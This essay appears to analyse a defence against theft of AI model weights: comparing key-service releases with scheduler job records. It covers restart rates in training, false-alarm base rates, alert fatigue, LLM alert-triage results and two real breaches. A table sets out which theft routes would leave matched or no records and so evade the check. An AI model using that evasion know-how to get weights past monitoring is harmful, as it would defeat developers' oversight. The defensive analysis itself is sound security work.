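A large training run is easier to authorize than an autoscaled fleet because it is a single planned job that may last for months, with known owners and machines. But a fault in one machine can stop the entire run, so restarts are frequent.

*The Llama 3 Herd of Models* (Meta, 2024) reports 466 interruptions during 54 days of training on 16,384 GPUs. Of these, 47 were planned and 419 were unexpected. Confirmed or suspected hardware problems caused about 78 percent of the unexpected interruptions.

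The run stopped about once every 2.8 hours. That figure includes planned maintenance and other causes, though later papers sometimes present it as the rate of hardware failures. About 327 interruptions involved hardware, or one every four hours.

The number of key releases depends heavily on how a job recovers from each interruption. *MoFa* (2025) distinguishes two kinds of recovery in Kubernetes. If the scheduler can identify the faulty pods, it moves only those pods to new machines and restarts the training processes. If the cause is unknown, it reschedules every machine in the job.

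With eight GPUs per host, a run of Llama 3's size would use 2,048 hosts. If every host requested the key again after each of the 466 interruptions, the run would produce about 954,000 releases in 54 days, or 17,700 a day. That is more than the invented inference fleet produces with four hosts per replica. If each interruption led to one replacement host and the others kept their data keys, the run would produce only about nine releases a day after the initial start. Meta didn't report either number, and a real run could fall anywhere in between.

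*Robust LLM Training Infrastructure at ByteDance* (Wan, Liu and colleagues, 2025) gives more recent figures for two production training jobs on a cluster of 9,600 GPUs, or 1,200 hosts. One had 175 incidents in three months and the other had 125 in one month, or about two and four a day. A smaller job on 1,000 GPUs needed 28 separate runs in 10 days. This rate is similar to one in *TrainMover* (2024), which cites an average of 7.9 hours between failures for a 1,024-GPU job at Meta, although ByteDance's count also includes restarts for changes to the training method.

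In the two large ByteDance jobs, the kind of mismatch to expect depends on the response to an incident. The system resolved 143 incidents in the first job and 80 in the second by removing suspect machines and restarting. If the replacement machines requested the key before the host list changed, their releases would be unmatched. The remaining 32 and 45 incidents led to changed or restored code, usually on the same machines. If those machines requested the key again, their releases would be surplus unless the record included the new start.

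One incident can also lead to more machines being replaced than failed. When ByteDance's system can't find the fault quickly, it removes a whole group of machines that work closely together. Wan and colleagues describe a group of eight in which usually only one or two are faulty. Six or seven healthy machines then leave the job as well, and eight replacements may request the key.

ByteDance prepares some replacement machines in advance. For a job on 1,024 machines, Wan and colleagues kept four on standby with the software already installed. When a host fails, a standby joins the job without going through the full startup process. Unlike the warm inference replica in the earlier example, it doesn't need the weights until it joins, but the developer must allow for a host that joins the job later from the standby pool.

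A restart may not need a key release, because most hosts can resume from a readable copy of the model's state. ByteDance's system saves copies of the state in the training machines' memory and on their local disks, with backups on other machines. An encrypted copy may need a different weight key from the original file, and the job record would then have to list both keys.

Smaller projects often recover by hand, which creates record-keeping problems. The *Salamandra Technical Report* (2025) says that engineers had to submit a new job whenever an error interrupted training, although Slurm can automatically start one job after another. A new job number needs its own approval or a recorded link to the approved job. The team that trained the model in *LLM360 K2* (2025) had hardware problems almost every week. It replaced a failed machine with one from a pool of four backups and relaunched the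 job.

*L4* (2025) examined failures in training jobs that used 941 accelerators on average and found that 74.1 percent occurred during repeated training steps. By then, a job has normally loaded its starting weights, so restarting it loads weights a second time.

### Evaluation and research jobs

The largest training runs are few, but a developer may have thousands of smaller jobs. Wan and colleagues counted 778,135 training jobs on ByteDance's platform in three months, or roughly 8,600 a day. Those jobs had 55,365 incidents, including 9,582 manual restarts to change code or data. Even if every incident affected a different job, about 93 percent of jobs had none. For most jobs, the developer's main task is to record one start correctly.

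Evaluation jobs load a model, test it and stop. *Characterization of Large Language Model Development in the Datacenter* (2024) found that 6.7 percent of evaluation tasks in one cluster had errors, but it recorded no failures of GPUs or the links between them in those tasks. Shorter jobs give hardware less time to fail. The study also found that developers usually restarted interrupted training jobs by hand.

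A greater difficulty with research is that the scheduler may not know how often a job will load weights. Suppose a researcher compares ten saved versions of a model in one session. The scheduler records one job on one host, while the key service may log ten releases. If the researcher then notices something odd and reloads the third version, the key service may log an eleventh. That release is legitimate, but nobody could have predicted it from the original job entry.

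A developer could ask the researcher to request an allowance in advance, such as 15 loads of those ten models before 18:00. This would prevent a few repeated loads from raising an alarm, but any unused loads would remain available to someone who took over the session. Alternatively, the loading program could register each load with the scheduler before requesting the key. That would require more engineering but leave fewer unused loads available.

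### Which disagreements a third record can explain

A failure or deployment log can often show why the first two records don't match. The table is based on the assumption that the log has survived and that the program requesting the key can't edit it.

| Disagreement | Record that may explain it | What can remain uncertain |
|---|---|---|
| A new host requests the key for an existing job | Replacement or preemption log | Little, if the entry gives both hosts and the time |
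| The same host requests the key again | Crash or code-update log | Whether the restarted program or somebody else made the request |
| Releases exceed the approved number of replicas | Deployment log | Whether every release belongs to the deployment |
| The release came hours before the replica entered service | Warm-pool log | Little, if the log includes the time of loading |
| A load has no release | Cache or weight-transfer log | Whether the earlier copy of the weights was itself legitimate |
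| Two releases follow one timeout | Loading program's log | Which release it received, if the first reply got lost |
| A research session reloads a model | Session log, if there is one | Whether the researcher intended the load |
| An engineer starts a replica by hand | Incident record, if somebody opened one | Whether the release was part of the repair |

The most useful record shows what the system did, because finding out why may take much longer. About 11 percent of the incidents in ByteDance's three-month count had no clear error message, and one of these took engineers more than an hour and a half to diagnose. In another case, the system removed and replaced six machines in a stalled job, but engineers needed several days of testing to find the two faulty ones. A reviewer could have used the removal log to explain new key releases immediately, without waiting for the diagnosis.

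The explanation also has to account for the number of releases. If a host crashed once, the crash can explain one extra release on that host, but not three. The matching program should therefore add one slot for each confirmed restart and apply the usual conditions to that slot. If it instead ignored all surplus releases for the next hour, it could miss unauthorized ones.

In the hypothetical fleet, autoscaling, deployment and preemption account for 3,900 of the 4,000 daily starts. Separate systems make those decisions and can log them without relying on the host that receives the key. The other 100 starts follow crashes and host failures, and the best evidence for them may be on the machine that failed. Sending crash reports to another system as crashes occur would preserve more of that evidence.

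Emergency work needs a recorded explanation before the key is released. A developer could keep a small approval system that doesn't depend on the scheduler and require two engineers to list the model, the hosts and an end time before anyone starts a replica. The matching program could then treat that approval as a temporary job entry. If an engineer skipped this step during an outage, a colleague could later confirm that the repair took place, but might be unable to show that a particular key release was part of it.

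## How many false alarms the check would raise

Somebody has to investigate every harmless release that the other logs can't explain. If there are too many of these, an improper release could set off an alarm and still escape notice. A sceptic might put the argument like this:

1. A large fleet makes many key releases.
2. Some share of the harmless ones stay unmatched.
3. Illegitimate releases are very rare.
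4. Investigators have limited time.
5. Therefore, investigators won't single out an illegitimate release, even when the check flags it.

The conclusion also depends on an unstated premise, that the alarm for the theft looks like all the others. An investigator could start with that alarm if it involved an unknown host at three in the morning while the rest involved the fleet's own machines during a deployment. But a careful thief would try to cause an ordinary alarm, so it seems fair to let the sceptic assume that the alarms look alike.

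### The base-rate argument

Let *I* mean that a release is illegitimate and *A* that it sets off an alarm. Bayes' rule gives the probability that an alarm is real:

P(*I* | *A*) = P(*I*) P(*A* | *I*) / [P(*I*) P(*A* | *I*) + P(not *I*) P(*A* | not *I*)]

P(*I*) is the base rate, the share of all releases that are illegitimate. P(*A* | *I*) is the detection rate, and P(*A* | not *I*) is the false-alarm rate, the share of legitimate releases that set off an alarm.

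Axelsson, in *The Base-Rate Fallacy and the Difficulty of Intrusion Detection* (2000), introduces the rule with a medical test. One person in 10,000 has a disease, and the test is right for 99 percent of sick people and 99 percent of healthy people. Among a million people, 99 of the 100 sick ones test positive, but so do 9,999 healthy ones. Someone who tests positive therefore has only about a 1 percent chance of being ill. Most people guess a much higher chance because they ignore how rare the disease is, a mistake called the base-rate fallacy.

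Axelsson then imagines a small computer network that produces a million log records a day. Two intrusions occur each day, and each leaves traces in ten records, so the base rate is 2 in 100,000. False alarms limit such a system far more than missed intrusions do. If a detector catches every intrusion and has a false-alarm rate of 1 in 100,000, two thirds of its alarms are real. If it catches only 70 percent of intrusions, 58 percent of its alarms are still real. But if the false-alarm rate rises to 1 in 1,000, only about 2 percent are real, even if the detector catches every intrusion.

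At that point, Axelsson expected people to stop caring about the alarm. He had no experiments on intrusion detection to support this, so he relied on studies of operators in power stations, mills and large ships. He took these studies to show that most operators lose faith in a device once half its alarms are false.

### One theft among 1.46 million releases

The invented inference fleet makes 4,000 releases a day, or 1.46 million a year, one for each replica start. Suppose that one release a year is illegitimate and the check always flags it.

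| Share of harmless releases left unmatched | False alarms | False alarms per year | Chance that a given alarm is the theft |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 40 a day | about 14,600 | 1 in 14,601 |
| 0.1% | 4 a day | about 1,460 | 1 in 1,461 |
| 1 in 28,000 | 1 a week | 52 | 1 in 53 |

A matching program that handles 99 percent of harmless releases correctly would still raise more than 14,000 false alarms alongside the one for the theft. Even at one false alarm a week, only about 2 percent of alarms would be real, which is the level at which Axelsson expected operators to give up. For an alarm to have even odds of being real, the fleet could raise only one false alarm a year.

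Still, a 2 percent hit rate is much more manageable with one alarm a week than with a hundred a day. Axelsson's imaginary security officer has other duties and can't investigate a hundred alarms a day properly, but someone with one alarm a week could spend a whole day on it. Axelsson anticipated this argument and doubted it, because he thought people would learn to ignore alarms that were usually false even if they had time to investigate them all. Much of the disagreement about reconciliation is over whether he was right.

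The rates in the table are guesses, because nobody seems to have published the share of weight-key releases that stay unmatched. Air-gapped networks, which have no connection to the internet, offer a loose comparison. Many networks that hold Secret and Top Secret material test automatically for internet connections. One expert told RAND that unintended communication events occurred about 300 times a year on networks of this kind.

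For the invented fleet, 300 false alarms a year would mean that one harmless release in about 4,900 went unmatched. The comparison is imperfect because RAND counted real connections, not false alarms, and doesn't say whether the count covers one network or several. But an air-gapped network should have no such connections. If some of the most carefully guarded networks have hundreds, keeping false alarms to 52 a year looks ambitious for a fleet that changes all day.

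### Separate keys for training, research and serving

A developer can reduce the number of releases under each key by using separate weight keys for training, research and serving users. Suppose an unreleased model has its own key and 50 releases a day. If 0.1 percent of the harmless releases stay unmatched, the check raises a false alarm for that key about once every 20 days, or 18 times a year. An investigator could examine those thoroughly before turning to the serving fleet's 1,460 false alarms a year.

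Separate keys help because a credential for the serving fleet can't unlock the research models, so a routine restart in the serving fleet can't cause an alarm on the research key. They don't reduce the total number of false alarms.

However, a thief can choose which key to target. If a developer serves a model publicly and also studies it in the lab, either key may unlock the same weights, and theft is harder to spot among the serving key's noisier releases. Separating the keys therefore helps most with models that aren't yet in wide use. These may well be the most valuable models, but the benefit shrinks when they launch.

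A smaller pool of releases can also have a higher unmatched rate, because researchers reload weights without planning to. If a research key had 300 releases a day and 2 percent stayed unmatched, it would cause six false alarms a day, compared with four from a serving fleet with 4,000 releases and 0.1 percent unmatched. Research sessions need better records before a separate key would keep their false alarms low.

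### Clearing mismatches by rule

The share of releases that stay unmatched depends on how many mismatches a program can clear using other logs before a person sees them. If 1 percent of releases fail the initial match, the fleet has 280 mismatches a week, and the program has to clear 279 of them to leave one alarm a week.

This is demanding but not absurd, because most mismatches probably have ordinary causes. For *99% False Positives*, Alahmadi, Axon and Martinovic (2022) interviewed 21 people who worked in seven security operations centers, the teams that monitor an organization's security alarms. Interviewees distinguished false alarms, where nothing relevant had happened, from "benign triggers", where the rule worked as intended but the activity had a legitimate explanation. They attributed most of their false positives to benign triggers. A key release that matches no job because a host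 swap went unrecorded is a benign trigger, and the explanation often exists somewhere in the company.

The cause of unusual activity can be hard to find. One interviewee's team saw a flood of unusual network traffic and asked the networking staff, who sat next to them but didn't know what it was. The traffic came from a new security tool that somebody had installed without telling the team.

Cloudflare, a company that protects and speeds up websites, has used the records of one system to clear alarms from another. Its customers' websites need certificates, which are digital documents that let a browser check a site's identity. Public logs list new certificates, and Cloudflare emails subscribers when one appears for their site, in case somebody obtained it improperly. Yang and Nakarikanti explain in *Certificate Transparency Monitoring is now generally available* that Cloudflare itself had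 obtained most of the certificates that triggered unneeded alerts, through routine renewals. One customer admitted to having stopped reading the alerts before turning them off on every site.

Cloudflare now compares each log entry with its own record of certificate orders and sends an alert only if it finds no order. This reconciliation covers more than 650,000 domains. Yang and Nakarikanti don't say by how much the number of alerts fell.

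Cloudflare's main difficulty was timing. Each certificate appears in the public logs twice, first as a preliminary version and then as the final one. The alerting system already used an identifier that the ordering system received only with the final version, so a lookup after the preliminary entry would have found nothing and triggered a false alarm. Cloudflare switched to a fingerprint of the certificate's public key, which exists before either version is logged and is the same for both. For weight keys, this is a good reason to give each host start a unique number before the host requests the key, instead of trying to link the records afterwards.

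Cloudflare's link is also hard to fake, because an outsider can't make a valid request for one of its public keys without the matching private key. Many rules for clearing key releases would be weaker. For example, a crash log can't prove who requested the key again. Clearing the release anyway lowers the false-alarm rate but may also lower the detection rate, so a developer should test each rule on simulated thefts as well as past false alarms.

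Another option is to wait before responding to a mismatch. *Intrusion-Detection Policies for IT Security Breaches*, a study in an operations research journal, treats acting on every signal as too costly and ignoring signals as pointless, and proposes policies based on a waiting time. For key releases, waiting is appropriate only when a mismatch has a plausible routine cause, because a thief may be copying the weights in the meantime.

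The remaining alarms are also worth studying. Erbacher (2022), in *Base-Rate Fallacy Redux and a Deep Dive Review in Cybersecurity*, argues for analyzing false positives as deeply as true positives. If an investigator finds that one faulty script causes 30 of the 40 daily mismatches, repairing it removes over 10,000 alarms a year. Writing an exception for the script would also stop those alarms, but a thief could exploit the exception.

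If the autoscaling, deployment and preemption logs could explain every mismatch they cover, only the invented fleet's 100 daily starts after crashes and host failures could raise false alarms. At one false alarm a week, one in 700 of those starts would go unexplained. That rate seems achievable, but only if the failed machines' records survive.

### Grouping a deployment's mismatches into one alert

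Mismatches tend to arrive in clusters, which the table's averages don't show. Suppose the fleet's 280 weekly mismatches all occur during a deployment on Tuesday. A theft on any other day would raise the only alarm that day, and the base-rate argument would hardly apply. But a thief who knew the schedule would wait for Tuesday. According to Axelsson, security experts have long known that the best time to evade an ordinary alarm is when the facility is busy, because staff are used to false alarms.

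If a deployment creates 280 mismatches for one reason, grouping them lets an investigator confirm the reason once and close them together. Over a year, this could replace 14,600 alerts with 52.

The group might contain 281 releases, with the extra one being a theft. An investigator who sees a real deployment and a convincing explanation could then close all 281. Checking a random sample of 14 doesn't help much, because the chance that it includes the theft is about 5 percent.

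A safer approach is to group the alerts but still match each release to a start in the deployment log. If there are 281 releases and 280 starts, one release stays unmatched. Investigators then read one message instead of 281, and that message includes the unmatched release.

### How rare thefts are

The sceptic's assumption of one theft a year may be generous to the check, because the real number may be much lower. If the fleet suffers one theft in 20 years, there are 292,000 false alarms for each theft at the 1 percent rate. Even at one false alarm a week, there are 1,040.

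Investigators who examine only some alarms may still detect a theft if it causes several. If they examine a random fraction *f* of alarms and a thief causes *n* of them, the chance that they examine at least one of the thief's is 1 − (1 − *f*)^*n*. When *f* is 10 percent, that chance is 10 percent for a single improper release and 65 percent for ten. Random examination therefore helps more against a clumsy intruder who tries several hosts than against a careful one who needs only a single release.

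Other evidence can raise the odds that a mismatch is a theft, even when there is only one release. Suppose a learned alert, such as one for an unfamiliar network address, goes off for half of all thefts but only 1 percent of harmless mismatches. At the table's highest rate, it would go off for about 146 of the year's 14,600 false alarms. Investigators who checked the mismatches with alerts first would find the theft half the time, after about a hundredth of the work. They would still need to check the rest, because the other half of thefts would be among them.

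### What alarms do to the people who investigate them

No published study seems to cover people who investigate weight-key alarms, so the evidence on workload comes from ordinary security operations centers. Alahmadi and colleagues surveyed 20 practitioners. Fourteen agreed that their monitoring tools frequently produced false positives, and two disagreed. Twelve found the number of alerts from most intrusion detection systems overwhelming.

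The "99%" in the study's title is the impression of one interviewee, who said that 99 percent of alarms were false but that staff had to look at them anyway. *CORTEX* (2025), which proposes a team of AI agents for handling alerts, cites the figure as a finding of empirical studies, alongside industry estimates of 40 to 45 percent. Impressions in the survey varied widely. One respondent considered 1 in every 100 investigated alerts a real threat, while another put it at 50 in every 200.

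*Matched and Mismatched SOCs* (Kokulu, Soneji and colleagues, 2019), which interviewed staff at security operations centers, offers some contrary evidence. According to Alahmadi and colleagues, it found that analysts didn't regard false positives as a major issue. The disagreement may be partly about words, since an analyst who calls a benign trigger a correct alarm won't count it as false. Both studies record opinions, so neither can show how many real attacks people miss because of false alarms.

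In 2013, the retailer Target's new detection software spotted malware that thieves were using to steal customers' card data. The security team in Bangalore passed the alarm to Minneapolis, where nobody acted on it. Alahmadi and colleagues suggest that the staff may have been sceptical of the alarm. That would fit Axelsson's prediction, though one case can't establish the cause.

Cloudflare's own experience is closer to reconciliation. Its *Addressing the unauthorized issuance of multiple TLS certificates for 1.1.1.1* (2025) reports that a certificate authority called Fina issued 12 certificates for one of Cloudflare's internet addresses without permission between February 2024 and August 2025. Cloudflare found no evidence that anyone had abused them, but it learned of them from outside reports. iTnews' *Cert authority issued multiple rogue TLS credentials for Cloudflare DNS* quotes the company's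 explanation that its system failed to raise alerts for that kind of certificate, that it had too many certificates to review by hand, and that the monitoring was so noisy that it hadn't switched on alerts for all its domains. Noise wasn't the only cause, but Cloudflare has plenty of security expertise and still responded to noise much as the sceptic would predict.

People also make mistakes on alarms they do examine. In *Can SOC Operators Explain their Decisions while Triaging Alarms?*, Moosmann, Pekaric and Apruzzese (2026) showed 12 employees of one security operations center real alarms from their own workplace. The employees correctly separated true alarms from false ones in 83 percent of cases, but could hardly ever justify their answers correctly. The percentage is only a rough guide because the sample was so small. For key releases, the lack of correct justifications is more worrying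 than the error rate, because an investigator who closes cases on instinct may be right for months and then dismiss an alarm caused by a real theft. A developer could require investigators to attach the specific record that explains the release before closing a case.

### Automated triage

Language models could do much of this checking, and evidence on how well they do it improved in 2026. In *From Investigation Failures to Reliable SOC Agents*, Tsegai, Kantchelian and colleagues (2026) replayed four days of recorded activity from a simulated company under attack. They selected 1,247 alerts, of which 225 related to the attack, and asked OpenAI's GPT-4.1 to search the logs and decide whether to dismiss each alert or pass it to a person. Across five common ways of organizing its work, the model missed between 40.4 and 70.2 percent of the attack alerts.

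One reason for the misses is that the model tended to treat empty search results as a sign that an alert was harmless. With a method called ReAct, in which the model chooses each search after seeing the result of the last, it dismissed 30.3 percent of attack alerts when at least one search found something, but 98.6 percent when every search came back empty. An unmatched key release raises an alarm because no job record explains it, so an automated investigator that treated empty results this way would tend to close the cases that reconciliation is meant to find.

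Asking the model to check its own work made the results worse. One self-review method corrected 16 wrong decisions but changed 79 right ones to wrong. Tsegai and colleagues did much better with their own system, AIDA, in which one agent proposes a decision, a second challenges it and a third judges. AIDA dismisses an alert only after finding positive evidence that the activity was harmless or completing a sufficiently complete search. It missed 3.1 percent of attack alerts and passed 18.4 percent of all alerts to people, including about 12 of the 1,022 harmless ones.

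If those rates carried over to the invented fleet, AIDA would cut 14,600 false alarms a year to about 170, or one every two days, and would still forward the alert for the theft 97 times out of 100. That would largely answer the sceptic. But nearly all the attack alerts in the test came from two noisy kinds of scanning aimed at a web server, which look nothing like a single extra key release.

The other recent results come from smaller tests. In *Before You Hand Over the Wheel* (2026), GPT-5 correctly dismissed all 30 false alarms in one dataset but missed one of the five real threats. Claude Sonnet 4.5 found every real threat in another dataset but misjudged 4 of 50 false alarms. GPT-5's perfect score on false alarms is weak evidence, because a system that wrongly flags one harmless case in 20 would make no mistakes in 30 cases about a fifth of the time. Developers have released stronger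 models since, so these error rates may be out of date. A developer would have to measure the rates again on its own key releases, using simulated thefts whose only trace is a missing job.

### Inspecting every remaining case

If a key is valuable enough, a developer could investigate every alarm. At half an hour per case, four false alarms a day take about 730 hours a year, less than half of one person's working time. At $100 an hour, that costs $73,000. Forty a day would need about four people and cost $730,000 a year, still under 1 percent of the $78 million that RAND cites for training GPT-4. The sceptic's premise that time is limited is therefore weak if the limit is money.

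The concern about false alarms is stronger when it is about investigators' attention. Somebody who has closed 1,400 harmless cases in a row will expect the next one to be harmless too, and a higher budget doesn't change that. One possible remedy is to raise the base rate by having a colleague make an unannounced test release that looks like a theft, once a week on a supervised host. At four false alarms a day, about one alarm in 29 would then be something investigators are supposed to catch, instead of one in 1,461. The developer would also learn how many of the test releases investigators missed.

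## Which thefts the check would reveal

A theft sets off an alarm only if it causes a key release that matches no authorized job. Some thefts don't cause such a release, although the false-alarm calculations assumed that every theft sets off an alarm.

### What a match proves

If a release meets the four conditions and a slot is open for it, it fits an authorized job. This doesn't prove that the job made the request, because someone who controls the host can make a request that looks the same.

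A match also covers only the key release itself, because the key service can't observe what the host does afterward. If an intruder on the host copies the data key or the decrypted weights, the log entry is the same as for a normal load. Similarly, in Fabbri and LeFevre's hospital audit, an appointment couldn't show what a doctor did with a patient's file after opening it.

A leaked data key stays useful for as long as anyone has a file that it opens. Re-encrypting the stored weights with a new data key protects the new file, but not any copy a thief has already made of the old one. Pattern Labs and Anthropic treat theft of the encrypted weights as a danger in itself because a thief could keep the file for years and wait for a way to decrypt it.

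### What the records would show for each kind of theft

Whether the check reveals a theft depends mostly on how the thief gets readable weights. If the thief has to request the key, the log will show a release that no authorized job needed. If the thief takes the weights from a job that was going to load them anyway, the log looks normal. A thief who finds a readable copy elsewhere never contacts the key service, so the log has no record of the theft.

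The table is based on three assumptions: the key log identifies the host, every load needs a new release, and no single intruder can write to both records.

| Theft | Expected outcome | Reason |
|---|---|---|
| Someone uses a job's credential from a foreign host | Unmatched | The host isn't on the job's list |
| An administrator requests the key directly | Unmatched | The administrator's own identity belongs to no job |
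| Someone makes an extra request on a genuine host | Surplus | The job needs only one release for that start |
| A compromised host loads the weights as scheduled | Matched | The job needed the release, and the theft happens afterwards |
| Hostile code gets into the approved loading program | Matched | The jobs that run the program are genuine |
| Someone submits a job through a hijacked but approved account | Matched, unless another person also has to approve the job | The job record shows an approved submitter |
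| Someone copies the encrypted file | No entry in either record | Copying the file doesn't require the key |
| Someone takes a copy of the weights that was never encrypted | No entry in either record | Reading the copy doesn't require the key |
| Someone takes over the cloud provider's key service | Uncertain | The provider runs both the service and its log |

The administrator's request is the clearest example of what reconciliation adds to ordinary access control. According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, an attacker might deceive or recruit someone who can use the key or edit its policy, take over that person's workstation, or find a leaked credential. In each case the key service would grant the request, but reconciliation would raise an alarm after the release.

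Whether the check reveals a theft through a hijacked account depends on the developer's approval rules. The matching program can't detect from the scheduler's record that someone else was using the account. If a second engineer has to approve every job that loads the weights, the intruder's job has no approval and its key release stays unmatched. But if an automatic rule approves whatever the account submits, the release matches an authorized job.

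A simpler safeguard would be to send each engineer a daily list of the jobs that loaded weights under their name. The engineer might notice a job they never submitted, much as a website owner might notice an unfamiliar certificate in one of Cloudflare's emails. This would probably work for someone who runs three jobs a day, but it would work badly for someone whose AI agents run three hundred.

Hostile code in the loading program could be worse than one compromised host, because it would affect every host that runs the program. Pattern Labs and Anthropic call the environment that builds this software "an extremely fruitful target", since the software runs where the weights are readable. If the hostile code gets in before the developer approves the program, even the attestation will look correct.

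Reconciliation is more likely to reveal a theft that uses an old loading program with a known flaw. Pattern Labs and Anthropic warn that an attacker could start a retired version if the key service still accepts it. A developer could add a fifth condition to the matching rule, requiring the software version in the attestation to be the one the job was supposed to run. A key release to a retired version would then be unmatched even on the right host. The key log would need to include enough of the attestation to identify the version.

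The key log offers almost no help in detecting the theft of readable copies of the weights. These copies exist before encryption unless the developer also trains the model inside an enclave. Pattern Labs and Anthropic recommend destroying them once the encrypted version is ready. If somebody loaded a forgotten copy on a monitored machine, the check could reveal it because the job would have no matching key release, but it would not detect a thief who took the copy elsewhere. The developer therefore needs to search separately for readable weights in backups, research folders and old training directories.

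The last row matters because a cloud provider has technical access to its own key service. According to Pattern Labs and Anthropic, the provider could bypass the access policy and use the service to decrypt weights. This might not create a normal log entry. Comparing the logs of two customer accounts wouldn't rule out such use either, because the same provider writes both.

No one seems to have published data on how often real or attempted weight thefts fall into each of these classes, so an overall detection rate can't be calculated from the table. Two large intrusions in other settings offer some evidence of what logs contain after a theft and what leads people to read them.

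### Capital One: useful logs and an outside tip

In March 2019, an intruder copied credit card applications and other records from the cloud storage of Capital One, an American bank. Capital One (2019) estimated that the breach affected about 100 million people in the United States and 6 million in Canada.

*Complaint for Violation of 18 U.S.C. § 1030(a)(2)* (Martini, 2019), an FBI agent's sworn statement, gives the most detailed account of the logs. It contains allegations from the start of the criminal case, but the log entries came from the bank. A misconfigured firewall let the intruder send commands to one of the bank's servers. The first command obtained a credential for a role whose name included "WAF", the usual abbreviation for a web application firewall. The second used that role to list more than 700 storage folders, and the third copied data from them.

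Capital One had encrypted the data, but it acknowledged that the intruder's access "also enabled the decrypting of data." It didn't explain how. The bank had plausibly used server-side encryption, in which case the stolen role's permissions would have been enough to decrypt the data. Most Social Security numbers stayed protected because the bank had replaced them with substitute values, and recovering the originals required a different method and keys.

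According to Martini, the bank's logs contained several clues:

- On March 12, somebody tried to reach the bank's data from an address belonging to a commercial VPN service.
- On March 22, the firewall role listed the storage folders several times from addresses that Martini believed to be part of the Tor network. The bank said the role didn't ordinarily list folders at all.
- The same day, the role copied files, some of them to another of the VPN service's addresses. It read one of these files at no other time between January 1 and July 20.
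- On April 21, the role listed the folders again, also from a VPN address.

Nobody at the bank appears to have connected these entries at the time. On July 17, 117 days after the copying began, a stranger emailed the bank's address for reporting security flaws. The email pointed to a public file on GitHub, a code-sharing site, that contained the intruder's commands. The bank matched the file's timestamp to an entry in its logs and confirmed the breach within two days.

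The breach closely resembles the first row of the table, where someone uses a job's credential from a foreign host. A firewall presumably has no scheduled job that reads credit card applications, so the expected number of key releases for that purpose would be zero. If the bank had compared decryptions with a list of authorized work, decrypting the first file should have raised an alarm. But neither Martini nor Capital One mentions a log of key requests, so this is an inference about records that may not have existed. With server-side encryption, the key log might also have omitted the VPN address.

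Access to model weights would be easier to check than access to the bank's data, because a developer has a small number of weight files and can require a job record for each load. A bank's programs read huge numbers of files, and nobody schedules each read individually.

The delay also shows the risk of deleting the log too soon. AWS's default history lasts 90 days, so if the March 22 key releases had been recorded only there, the records would have disappeared in June, almost a month before the tip.

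Someone also has to respond to what good logs show. The OCC (2020), the American agency that supervises national banks, found that Capital One had failed to establish adequate controls against data loss and "effective dispositioning of alerts", a process for deciding what to do about each alert. The bank neither admitted nor denied this. The finding makes it harder to assume that one more alarm would have ended the breach. However, it concerns the bank's preparation for its move to the cloud around 2015, so it doesn't prove that an alert went off in March 2019 and somebody dismissed it.

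### Storm-0558: tokens that Microsoft never issued

The second intrusion was a login forgery much like the SAML attack that MITRE ATT&CK describes. In 2023 a group that Microsoft calls Storm-0558 used a stolen signing key to forge tokens, the signed passes that Microsoft's mail servers accept as proof of identity. The fullest public account is the *Review of the Summer 2023 Microsoft Exchange Online Intrusion* (2024) by the Cyber Safety Review Board, a US panel of government and private-sector experts. The Board reports that investigators linked the group to China. Storm-0558 read mail at 22 organizations and in more than 500 individual accounts, and took about 60,000 emails from the State Department alone.

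The State Department was the first to notice the intrusion. Its security team had paid for a premium license that included a log of every access to a mailbox, and used the log to list the applications that opened mailboxes and compare each one's behavior with its usual pattern. On June 16, 2023, about a month after the intrusion began, a rule nicknamed "Big Yellow Taxi" raised several alerts.

According to the Cyber Safety Review Board, the activity that triggered the alerts could have passed for normal, and the rule had produced false alarms before. The team rated the event as moderate but investigated anyway and contacted Microsoft the same day. This is a counterexample to Axelsson's expectation that people stop responding to unreliable alarms, although it involves a single well-staffed team. Few if any of the other victims had bought the log, and few organizations with the log studied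 it closely.

State's rule was closer to a learned alert than to reconciliation. It would be hard to record a reason for each email access, because people open email whenever they like.

The closer parallel came ten days later, when Microsoft found that its system had, in the Board's words, "accepted a token that it had not issued." The company had first assumed that the intruders had stolen credentials or taken over devices. No source other than its identity system should have been able to make the tokens. The 2016 key that signed them was no longer supposed to sign new tokens, and it should never have worked for business accounts.

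The Cyber Safety Review Board recommends that cloud companies record every token when they issue it and check that record when someone presents it. Google already did this for as many of its tokens as it could. The Board considers the method impossible for outside services that rely on a cloud company's logins. For the mail servers, though, it could have stopped the forged tokens instead of flagging them later.

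Microsoft's investigation was also easier because its own systems stopped signing with the stolen key once the company revoked it, so every later use had to be hostile. A developer can apply this to retired models. If no job is allowed to load a retired model, every release of its weight key is unmatched, and even one alarm a year deserves a full investigation.

The Storm-0558 intrusion still differs from weight theft because, after stealing the key, the group had to keep presenting tokens to Microsoft's servers to read mail. It had access to some mailboxes for at least six weeks. CISA, the American cybersecurity agency, concluded that the group couldn't avoid creating entries in the mailbox log. Microsoft could also end the access by revoking the key. A developer can't revoke stolen weights, and using them leaves no such entries.

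The theft of the signing key is the better comparison, and the investigation into it is discouraging. Microsoft investigated 46 hypotheses, including an insider and a quantum computer that could break encryption. Nine months after discovering the intrusion, it still didn't know how or when the key was stolen. It had publicly suggested that the key was in a file saved after a software crash in 2021, but later acknowledged that it had found no such file containing the key.

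The Cyber Safety Review Board therefore recommends logging all access to systems that hold such keys, analyzing the logs continuously, and keeping them for at least two years after a key expires. For a weight key, that would mean keeping the release log long after the model is retired.

An outsider's email exposed the first intrusion, and a baseline alert exposed the second. Nobody was running a reconciliation check in either case, so the argument for matching depends on what such a check would probably have found.

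### Would a capable state choose a route that matches?

Critics can object that the check would catch careless insiders and ordinary criminals but miss the attackers that RAND considers most dangerous. A well-funded state would learn that the developer compares key releases with jobs, and would steal the weights from inside a genuine job so that the key releases matched.

Storm-0558's history supports much of this. Google linked at least one entity connected with the group to a 2009 campaign against Google and dozens of other companies. Those attackers studied where companies kept the source code for their login systems, which engineers worked on it and how they managed their keys. In 2021, Storm-0558 entered Microsoft's network through an engineer's account and searched for documents about identity systems. In 2023 it sometimes used servers near its victims, probably to blend in with normal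 traffic. Microsoft believes the group also limited its targets to reduce the risk of detection. A group with these habits would presumably study a developer's scheduler before touching its key service.

The objection also limits what a developer can conclude from a clean record. Let *p* be the chance, before looking at the records, that a theft happened during the year, and let *m* be the share of possible thefts that would leave no mismatch. Suppose that every release turns out to have an explanation, and that this would also be true in a year without a theft. The remaining chance of a theft is

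*pm* / (*pm* + 1 − *p*).

If *p* is 5 percent and half of possible thefts would leave no mismatch, a clean year lowers the chance of theft to about 2.6 percent. If nine in ten would leave none, the chance falls only to about 4.5 percent. A clean record is hardly evidence against theft by an attacker who can reliably choose a route that leaves no mismatch.

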